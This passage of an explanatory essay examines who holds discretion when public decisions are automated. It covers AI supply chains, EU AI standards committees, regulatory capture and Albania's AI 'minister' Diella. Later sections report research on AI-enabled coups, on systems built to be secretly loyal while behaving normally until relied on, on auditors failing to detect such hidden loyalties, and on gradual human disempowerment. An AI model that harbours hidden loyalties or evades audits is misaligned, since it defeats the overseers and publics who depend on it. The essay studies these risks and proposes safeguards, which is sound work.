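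Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of each company's view its "accountability horizon". A company usually knows the businesses it deals with directly, and perhaps their direct partners, but little beyond that. To judge whether the system is safe for stroke patients, someone would have to know both how the AI company trained the model and how the insurer uses it, and often nobody does. If the model underestimates how well older patients recover, every product built on it may have the same fault, and an insurer that notices too many refusals may be unable to trace the cause. The chain can also differ between cases, because one service's output may determine which company receives the data next.

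Language models make the problem worse because companies control them partly through written instructions that users do not see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but can see only those. A supplier could instruct the model to prefer short hospital stays, and the insurer might never find out.

None of this requires anyone to hide anything. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. But a company may also not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two companies' products interact. If nobody noticed a danger, a court would find no warning of it even with every confidential document in the supply chain.

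Some of these companies have much more power than others. A large provider has so many customers that it can offer non-negotiable contracts, change its service when it likes and disclaim liability for the results. Under data protection law, it may present itself as merely a processor acting on its customers' orders, even though it largely determines what their products can do. Cobbe and colleagues say these chains increasingly depended on Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2023, but conclude that typically no single company controls the whole chain.

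Several companies therefore each have part of the control, so it is too simple to say that it has moved from the nurse to "the designers". Nobody knows how common the longest and least visible supply chains are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the evidence on relationships between these companies as relatively underdeveloped.

### Who writes the standards

One response to this complexity is to have experts set standards that every supplier must meet. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2024), in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, objects that this moves political decisions to another place the public cannot reach. He uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for politics inside a specialised group, such as data scientists or a standards committee. Members settle disagreements by shared methods and rules of evidence, so people without the right training have little say. Such a group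 might debate how accurate a child-protection model should be, but it rarely considers whether a state should use software to judge families at all.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks that a human reviewer for every decision would not be enough either, because some harms appear only in the aggregate. In Kentucky, the authorities withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but social work remained automated and social workers did not regain their old role. He wants legislation to authorise each government use of AI, or each range of uses. He also wants a supervisory body independent of the executive, and citizens' assemblies in which the public would decide what AI may be used for and what values should apply, leaving most technical details to specialists.

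The EU's AI Act gives standards committees much of this power. The Act states requirements such as human oversight in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards, which the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Once the Commission has endorsed a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The committees will therefore help decide what the human oversight required by Article 14 means in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that this work involves "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical matters.

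CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members of the committee, JTC 21, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else attends a meeting or whom they work for. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

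This count is rough because it leaves out members who do not mention the committee online, and it comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. A majority of seats also does not prove that companies got the standards they wanted. But the Commission does not dispute that industry predominates. It told Corporate Europe Observatory that technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that civil society is better represented in this work than in setting standards for other safety laws.

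Consultants on the committee do not have to declare publicly who is paying them. Some participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. One anonymous participant recalled that people from seven countries made very similar arguments and turned out to have the same line manager. These recollections are unverified, but they describe how a company could make its own view look like a European consensus.

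The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting. Yet when the group asked for the experts' affiliations, officials said they held no documents showing them. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials observe the committee's work without a vote. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act before endorsing it, and national governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. The Commission can therefore reject a bad standard, but it may not know who its drafters were working for. Academics at the University of Birmingham have proposed that the Commission also issue its own specifications, after a more open process in which the public can take part.

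### Known companies with hidden roles

Those who place control with designers, suppliers and buyers agree that discretion moves when an agency automates its decisions, that it often moves out of public view, and that some of the people who receive it have a financial interest in the outcome. But they generally expect those people to work for companies whose names are already known, even when the companies' role is hidden. They also deny that a supervisor at the end of the process did much to prevent hidden influence. Researchers such as Ben Green and Madeleine Elish go further, warning that a powerless supervisor can lend a bad system credibility or take the blame for it.

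In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a lawsuit against iTutorGroup for $365,000. The commission had alleged that the company's hiring software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, more than 200 qualified applicants in all. The applicants knew which company had turned them down, but not the rule used to reject them. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026), a paper for the digital rights group Masaar, cites the case in arguing that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over a system's design, data and business relationships. The paper argues that responsibility should also grow when the company alone holds the evidence that people would need to challenge a decision.

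But the cases are not a fair sample, because they come mostly from lawsuits, audits and records requests, which tend to begin with a known agency or company. A secret sponsor who was never caught would not appear in any of them, so they cannot show how rare such sponsors are. The consultants on JTC 21 are another reason not to assume that every interested party is publicly known. If a consultant argues for a weaker standard on behalf of an undeclared client, that client is a secret party in the strict sense. Corporate Europe Observatory has not shown that any such client changed a standard, but under the current rules an outsider would struggle to find out.

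## The case that automation weakens interest groups

Some scholars expect automation to weaken interest groups, because bribes and favours have to reach a person, and software that decides cases leaves these groups fewer people to approach. When people make the decisions, a builder who wants a permit can take the inspector to dinner, and a clerk can move a cousin's application to the top of the pile. Even a company that secretly pays a consultant on a standards committee has to persuade the other members.

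Software also applies the same rule to everyone. If the stroke patient's insurer approves every stay that scores above 60, a friend of the medical director needs the same score as a stranger. If the insurer keeps proper logs, they show the data, software version and score behind each decision, whereas an official's file usually holds only the reasons the official chose to write down.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better records reduce petty corruption. In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues studied an Indian scheme that pays poor rural households for manual work. Local officials used to receive money in advance and account for it later. In part of the state of Bihar, the government began releasing money only after officials had entered the details of the work in a central database. Spending fell by 24%, although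 people did at least as much work as before. The official records contained fewer fake households, and the personal wealth of the scheme's officials fell by 10%. However, workers waited longer for their pay. The software also did not judge who deserved work, so the study is better evidence for keeping records than for automating decisions.

### Coglianese and Lehr's defence of automated government

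In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded that American agencies that used machine-learning systems responsibly could mostly let them decide individual cases, or even make rules, without breaking constitutional or administrative law.

Coglianese and Lehr's discussion of delegation bears most directly on hidden interests. Congress may hand power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Coglianese and Lehr think machine learning fits this rule well, because someone has to state the system's goal as a quantity to maximise or minimise. Courts are more suspicious when Congress hands public power to private parties. In 1936, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Private parties may use such power for their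 own benefit, but Coglianese and Lehr argue that software has no business of its own to favour.

They also consider due process, the constitutional duty to treat people fairly before taking something from them. American courts weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake, and what a better procedure would cost. A system that makes fewer mistakes than officials could do well on this test even if nobody hears each case in person.

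In a second article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they distinguish the public's ability to see what government is doing from government's duty to give reasons for it. They argue that neither requires an agency to reveal everything about its software. It might be enough to explain which goal the agency chose, what data it used and how the system performed in tests. This would partly satisfy Danaher, although a citizen might still not learn how the system combined the factors in her own case.

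The reply to the objection about private power holds only if public officials set the software's goal. When an agency buys a finished product, the supplier may already have set that goal, much as Mulligan and Bamberger think Wisconsin left the decision about using gender to Northpointe. The objection then applies to the supplier, which, unlike the software, has a business to favour.

### Examining software and examining people

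In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that an algorithm can be easier to examine than a human mind. A manager who turns down a woman for a job can nearly always offer a respectable reason, and may sincerely believe it, but nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a man's name on the application to check.

Detecting discrimination by people takes some effort. In a 2004 experiment, Mullainathan and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent about 5,000 fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names. The experiment revealed discrimination across the job market, but it could not prove that any particular manager had discriminated.

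An examiner can change one detail of an application and run it through the software again, thousands of times if necessary. Kleinberg and his co-authors add that a court could ask the company to produce and justify each choice it made before training the system, such as what the system should predict. They don't think algorithms are inherently fair. Their argument depends on laws that make companies keep the data and records and open them to examination, and they accept that without such laws, algorithms could make discrimination harder to find.

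The same reasoning should apply to hidden interests. An insurer can tell its nurses in conversation to be stricter and leave no record, but to raise a threshold in an automated system it has to change the software, and an investigator who obtains both versions can compare them.

Examiners often struggle to get the records they need, as Brauneis and Goodman found with their records requests. An examiner also needs some idea of what to look for. If software that refers patients to clinics favours one chain, changing only the patient's age would not reveal this if the chain gains equally from patients of every age. Counting the patients each clinic receives could reveal it, but the pattern is harder to spot if the chain owns clinics under several names.

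### Stigler on who writes the rules

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies may want the state to subsidize them, fix prices, or keep out new competitors. Each company in a small industry gains a great deal from such a rule, while each customer loses so little that learning about it, let alone fighting it, is hardly worth the effort.

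In one test of his theory, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned many of them and so had more to gain, and where railways carried goods too far for lorries to compete and so had less to lose. This pattern fits the theory, though a correlation between states can't show who persuaded whom.

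If Stigler was right that the railways influenced weight limits on lorries, they did not have to bribe anyone at a weighing station, because an honest inspector who applied the limit equally to every driver was already helping them. Applying a rule equally stops officials from doing favours, but it does not protect against an interest group that has shaped the rule itself. Automation can even make such a rule more valuable to the group, since software will not let through the slightly overweight lorries that an inspector might ignore.

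### A hundred officials or one design choice

A small model makes the difference clearer. It is only an illustration, and all the figures are invented.

Suppose 100 officials at a public health insurer each assign 100 patients a year to clinics. A chain of clinics wants 500 patients who would otherwise go to its rivals. Each is worth €1,000 to the chain, for a total of €500,000. An official who suddenly sent it dozens of extra patients would stand out, so the chain needs all 100 officials to send it five each. Each official wants €3,000, so the bribes total €300,000. If each has a 2% chance of reporting the offer, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chain will probably be caught.

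Now suppose software assigns the patients and one designer decides how much weight to give a clinic's facilities. Changing that weight slightly moves the same 500 patients. Even if the designer demands €50,000 and is ten times as likely as an official to report the offer, the chain pays a sixth as much and has an 80% chance of keeping the offer secret.

| | 100 officials | One designer | Nine people who must all approve the change |
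|---|---|---|---|
| Patients moved | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Total bribes | €300,000 | €50,000 | €450,000 |
| Gain left for the chain | €200,000 | €450,000 | €50,000 |
| Chance that nobody reports it | 13% | 80% | 13% |

The last column adds eight more people, each as expensive and as likely to report as the designer, and requires all nine to approve any change to the weights. The chain's chance of keeping the secret falls back to about 13%, and the chain has little left to gain. An insurer could therefore regain with nine people the protection that 100 officials gave it. But nine colleagues who trust one another might approve a change without checking it, and then the chain would need to persuade only the first of them.

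The model also leaves out influence that nobody would think to report. A designer may sincerely come to prefer the chain's facilities after attending a conference the chain paid for. In a similar commercial case, a drug company paid a software supplier to shape the advice doctors saw.

Automation tends to make it harder to obtain a favour in a single case, but easier to capture decisions on a large scale. When officials decided each case, a family who wanted a place in a particular clinic could bribe one official for €3,000, with a 2% risk that the official would report them. In an automated system, no official decides the case, and the family would be unlikely to pay a designer €50,000 to alter the weights for 10,000 people.

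How far automation weakens interest groups depends on who can change the system and who can check it. Capture is harder when the rule is public and simple enough for a rejected applicant to recalculate the result, or when someone outside the agency must approve changes and keeps a copy of the log. It is easier when a single team can alter a secret threshold in a routine update, especially if the same supplier serves many agencies, so that one change affects them all.

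Bribery may move to the people who enter the data. A bribed caseworker could enter fictitious data, as Colorado's caseworkers did for better reasons, to help someone who didn't qualify. A fixed rule gives little protection if applicants can pay to have false data entered.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet and take charge of awarding state contracts. He described it as immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" but gave no details of human oversight or of safeguards against manipulation of the system.

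The existing process had not earned much trust. Several former ministers were in prison or facing trial when Rama made the announcement. Portali Fiks' *SPAK përfundon hetimet ndaj Belinda Ballukut, dosja dërgohet për gjykim në GJKKO* reports that in November 2026 prosecutors sent a former deputy prime minister, Belinda Balluku, and 27 other defendants for trial in a case about public tenders. That case is separate from the investigation of the agency that built Diella.

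Diella's appointment had less legal substance than the announcement suggested. The constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, and *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the appointment as symbolic. The Albanian Government's list of ministers makes Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry". So a named person must answer for Diella, although a Facebook user quoted by Tirana Times predicted, "The stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella."

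Parliament made little use of its first chance to question Rama. Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks during his presentation, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

### What Diella has done

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, where it helped people find and request documents. A few months later it gained a voice and an animated figure in traditional dress. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft. The Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker notes that the agency reports directly to the prime minister. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, adds that Diella uses technology from OpenAI.

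A month after the announcement, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found the same avatar on the portal, still giving simple answers. In August 2026, IntelliNews was still reporting that Diella would eventually help monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders. The government had promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

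On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system in which a central body will run purchases for state institutions. *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, so companies will no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that the government used the Diella avatar to introduce the plan in a video message.

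This could save companies time, and a shared file might make it harder to exclude a rival over a missing certificate. But it is far more limited than having software choose the winner. None of these accounts describes Diella awarding a contract, so Albania has not yet tested whether an automated award is less corrupt than a human one.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, had AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy placed under house arrest. They suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. According to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025), prosecutors say members of the group used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their appeals, so that companies chosen in advance would win. They accuse three businessmen of helping with fictitious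 invoices and sham bids.

The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) reported further allegations in August 2026. According to IntelliNews' summary, prosecutors accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Seizure orders covered more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

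The tenders that the group allegedly rigged did not include the development of Diella. When OCCRP reported, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted any of them, so the allegations had not been tried in court. The allegations also do not show that anyone tampered with Diella.

After that report, on 26 August, police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman who had evaded them for months and whom prosecutors describe as one of the group's leaders (*Arrestohet në Elbasan biznesmeni kontravers Ergys Agasi*, 2026). Two days later, a court kept him in custody. His lawyer said he now faced a new charge in place of hostage-taking, according to Portali Fiks' *GJKKO e la në burg, flet avokati i Ergys Agasit*.

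Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reports that by October Albania's High Court had released Karçanaj from house arrest, but required her to report to the authorities twice a month and barred her from leaving the country. On 12 October she appeared again before the prosecutors, who were investigating several high-value purchases in which the criteria may have favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

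Those criteria resemble the design choice in the model. If an official writes a tender so that only one company can meet its conditions, software that applies them correctly will pick that company every time. A competitor could appeal, unless he fears for his life. Automating the last step of such a tender would solve neither problem, and might make a rigged result look more impartial.

Albania may have less to lose from automation than the model implies, because a few senior people can control a large tender without the cooperation of a hundred independent officials. Publishing the criteria, having an outside body approve them and using software to score the bids could make rigging harder, as long as AKSHI did not control all three stages.

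A *New York Times* article republished in Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* raised the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Hoxhaj, an expert interviewed there, answered that "only time will tell", but noted that the government had not interfered in the investigation. In remarks published by the Albanian Government, Rama told AKSHI's staff that the agency was not beyond investigation and that the chipmaker Nvidia was ready to become a partner for Diella.

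## The case that capable AI could serve a hidden few, or no one

In the clinic chain model, software cut the number of people who had to take a bribe from a hundred to one. But the health insurer still employed many doctors, clerks and nurses who might notice something odd about where patients were going. The most alarmed writers on automation ask what happens once AI does those jobs too.

Some people fear that if AI can replace most officials, soldiers and office staff, a small group could seize a whole government. Others fear that institutions will then stop serving people even if no one seizes them. Both arguments are forecasts, and no documented case supports either.

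### Power without people who can refuse

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) uses two stories from Russian television to explain why an autocrat might prefer software to staff. Shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto a news broadcast with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the broadcaster RT, has since said that some of RT's presenters are not real people, and was pleased that they need no salary and won't get arrested.

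*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the fact that nobody seizes or holds a country alone. Soldiers and officials have to carry out the orders, and a plotter who expects many of them to refuse may never try. Other large undertakings also need people's consent. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI could do such work, a leader would no longer have to convince a workforce that the project was acceptable.

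Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a few people could use capable AI for their own ends. A head of state or a general could replace staff with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. Someone at an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to that person but behave normally until the army or the government relies on them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might stop them.

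Only the secretly loyal system serves someone whose identity is hidden. When a president staffs the army with obedient machines, everybody knows who the president is. When insiders monopolise the best AI, the public probably knows which company is involved but not what its leaders use the system for.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the AI that companies use internally, also concludes that AI could let a small group stage a coup that would once have required many conspirators. It adds that a company might gain power over a government without setting out to, if the government came to depend on the company's systems for critical operations.

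The coup argument depends on demanding conditions. The AI must outperform human experts at the tasks that matter for seizing power. Armies or ministries must give it real authority, unless it is strong enough to overpower them from outside. It must also obey whoever controls it, and the 80,000 Hours profile points out that plotters who doubted this might hold back for fear that it would turn on them. But they might need to control only part of an army. In several past coups, according to the profile, a few battalions took power by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

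### The proposed safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to adopt rules against using their systems for a coup, and to build systems that refuse to help with one even when ordered to by the head of the company or the government. Independent auditors would check for secret loyalties. Companies would also share their most capable systems with several parties, which could be legislators and auditors if a wider release would be dangerous. Governments would decide in advance what officials may use AI for, supervise the leading AI projects, and buy systems for the army and other critical services from more than one supplier.

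A system that refuses unlawful orders would provide some of the same protection as a soldier who might refuse them. However, a company that can retrain its system could remove the refusal, whereas a soldier's conscience does not depend on the people giving the orders. Outsiders therefore need to check that the system still refuses such orders.

Using several suppliers may protect a government less than it appears to. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilians could lose control of AI-run forces, compares using several suppliers to the old practice of dividing an army so that no single commander can seize power. Dividing AI systems helps only if no coalition can block every way of regaining control. Finding the smallest coalition that could do so is a hitting-set problem in mathematics, where the goal is to find the smallest group of elements that includes at least one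 from each of several sets.

For example, suppose a government has three ways to stop a coup, each of which fails if any part of it fails:

- supplier A's system, running in data centre X
- supplier B's system, also running in data centre X
- loyal human officers, using communications network Y

The two parties that control X and Y can together block all three. Hiring a third supplier that also uses data centre X would not change this. Moving supplier B to a different data centre would help, because a coalition would then need at least three members.

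Independent audits look further off. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House that they called "morally binding". According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. A board might catch a rogue engineer, but it is a weak check on a chief executive it supports.

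### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not depend on anyone plotting. It starts from the observation that governments, markets and cultures mostly give people what they want. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. But the paper suggests that the systems' need for people may matter more, and that we overlook this need because it has always been there. A business that ignored what people wanted would have few customers, and one that treated workers badly enough would have no staff. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

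States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday obedience to the law. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states to become more inclusive. A country that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need less cooperation. They tax their citizens little and can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

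AI could make every state more like a rentier state. Suppose the stroke patient is forty and depends on a public insurer. The government has a selfish reason to pay for his rehabilitation, because he may go back to work and pay taxes for another 25 years. If AI has taken over his job and AI companies supply most of the tax revenue, that reason disappears. The government might still pay because he has a vote or because it is the decent thing to do, but it would lose less by refusing.

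Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the replacement of people with AI. An insurer that has nurses review every claim will have higher costs than one that does not, and a country that keeps people in its ministries and army may fall behind a rival that replaces them. The results could look excellent at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. AI officials would not take bribes or build a following. But they also would not "challenge authority based on personal convictions", so the quality that makes them hard to corrupt also makes them unlikely to resist a bad government.

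The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

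Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. For instance, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their work or their taxes.

It's unclear how much of a state's good behaviour comes from needing its people. Pensioners do little paid work and can't go on strike, yet many democracies look after them fairly well because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs its workers, and that pensioners live in states that working people pay for and run. That's fair, but it also means nobody has observed a state that needs no one, so the central prediction is extrapolated from oil states.

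They suggest tentative remedies. They would first measure the problem, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex legislation has become. They say laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI's ownership of assets, but they expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps, since companies would profit from evading them and countries without them might grow faster. They also propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests, similar to the personal assistants Danaher considered. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

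### Who gains

A successful AI-enabled coup benefits whoever takes power, even if the public never learns who that is. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without anyone having to want that, could benefit many people at each step and perhaps nobody in the end. When an insurer replaces nurses with software, for example, the insurer saves money, the supplier sells more software, and customers may pay lower premiums.

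Kulveit and colleagues are not sure that even the owners of AI companies, who might seem the obvious winners, would stay in control. They cite Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who let AI systems make their investments could similarly no longer understand or direct how their money is used. Much of the power might then pass to the AI systems.

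Accountability would fail differently in the two cases. In Bovens's terms, a coup leaves an identifiable actor but may destroy the forum, because the new rulers can close the courts and dismiss parliament. Gradual disempowerment could leave every court and committee open, but no actor's explanation would account for the result. Each company could truthfully say that it automated its work because its competitors were doing so.

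A country could also experience both. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America in which elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and don't mind, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. In a more detailed fictional scenario from her written profile, a company named Apex has three of the nine seats on a classified council that oversees all American AI, and also supplies the AI systems that advise it. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. The other members know that Apex sits on the council, but can hardly tell that its systems favour it. To them, Apex is a known party with a secret role, like the insurer's supplier with its fee for refusals.

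### Rivals and small leads

The coup argument is weaker if several groups have equally good AI. As Cotra observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another. A company that tried to take over a country would also face that country's government, which has an army and can cut off the company's electricity.

Cotra thinks this balance might not survive an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could grow even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If the capacity of the best AI doubles every six months, the leader always has about 1.4 times its rival's capacity. If progress speeds up until capacity doubles every month, the same three-month lead gives it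 eight times its rival's capacity. The follower would catch up once progress slowed, so the leader would have to make its advantage permanent before then, for example by being first to claim unused resources.

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Routes led only by the heads of AI companies account for only about 8 of those percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company.

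These figures are one person's guesses, some of them combined in a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. They assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. But the reasoning behind them, that a government able to stop a company can also team up with it, doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If that reasoning is right, most of the danger comes from people who are already well known. Closer government oversight of AI companies, a proposed safeguard, might also make it easier for officials to seize power themselves, as the 80,000 Hours profile acknowledges.

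Rivalry between evenly matched companies or states might prevent any one of them from seizing control, but it offers less protection against gradual disempowerment, in which Kulveit and colleagues expect the competition itself to displace people.

### Slow institutions and indispensable engineers

Governments are often slow to adopt technology, and officials can resist a system that threatens them. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored, so even an authoritarian state could not easily impose software on its own staff.

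Some governments now want to adopt AI faster. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Such announcements don't always produce working systems, as Albania's AI minister shows. But Davidson and his co-authors could answer that competition with a foreign power may overcome the usual caution, especially in the army. A company can also use its most capable AI internally without waiting for any ministry to adopt it.

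Slow adoption would give people more time to respond to gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of it for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people steadily lose influence. Mass unemployment might lead to riots, bans or a financial crisis well before AI ran most institutions. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that a country which stopped would face pressure to resume once its rivals pulled ahead. Hadshar told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speeds and may not carry over to AI workforces.

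Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier raise a different problem for the would-be dictator, who needs engineers to build, maintain and retrain AI systems but can't judge the engineers' work. A ruler who replaces thousands of unreliable officials with AI therefore depends on a few technicians, who decide which threats the system flags and could delay a warning during a revolt. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the guards who made and unmade Roman emperors. When Russian IT specialists began to flee after February 2022, the Kremlin let tech workers defer conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Seven months later it exempted them from mobilisation.

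Many autocracies also have to rent their AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the UAE's giant new data centre, so a foreign government could interfere with it. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company switched them off for everyone until the US government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

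This makes a dictator's position less secure without doing much for citizens. A dozen engineers who control what the ruler sees are also a hidden few, and no voter or court can easily question them. The objection would also weaken if AI learned to maintain itself. Gunitsky doubts this will happen in the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would happen soon.

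### Keeping the secret

A system's secret loyalty would have to stay hidden for months or years in a company full of people capable of noticing it. Those people talk to each other, and some fall out with their bosses. Outsiders also examine widely used AI closely. In 2025, they soon noticed when someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar could reply that automation reduces the number of insiders. In the model of the clinic chain, a hundred officials would probably not have kept the secret, but five would have had a 90% chance of keeping it. An AI company whose systems do most of its research might need only a handful of employees who understand the whole project. Outside testers would also struggle if the company's AI were far ahead of anything they had. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) suggests that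 auditors are better at finding concealed aims in models when they know whom to suspect, but that detection rates remain low overall.

Low detection rates make a clean audit weak evidence that a system has no hidden loyalty, though they do not show that anyone has built a disloyal system for real use. The company's other defences therefore matter more, such as protecting whistleblowers and preventing any one person from changing a system alone. A president who openly put obedient AI in charge of the army would not need to get past an auditor. Preventing that would take a law on whom military AI must obey, and a parliament willing to enforce it before AI replaced the soldiers.

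## When the human is removed, who ends up deciding?

Takeovers by hidden AI are still forecasts, but governments have long been removing people from decisions about welfare debts, benefit fraud and home care. When some of these systems failed, courts and official inquiries worked out who had made the key choices. Two cases from Australia and two from the United States, none involving anything like today's AI models, test whether discretion moves when an agency automates a decision.

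### Robodebt

Australia reduces most welfare payments when recipients earn money, and it works out each payment fortnight by fortnight. The tax office usually had only a yearly total from each employer. Before 2015, when tax and welfare records disagreed, staff at the Department of Human Services picked out the most serious cases, questioned the recipients and, if necessary, got payslips from their employers. They handled about 20,000 cases a year.

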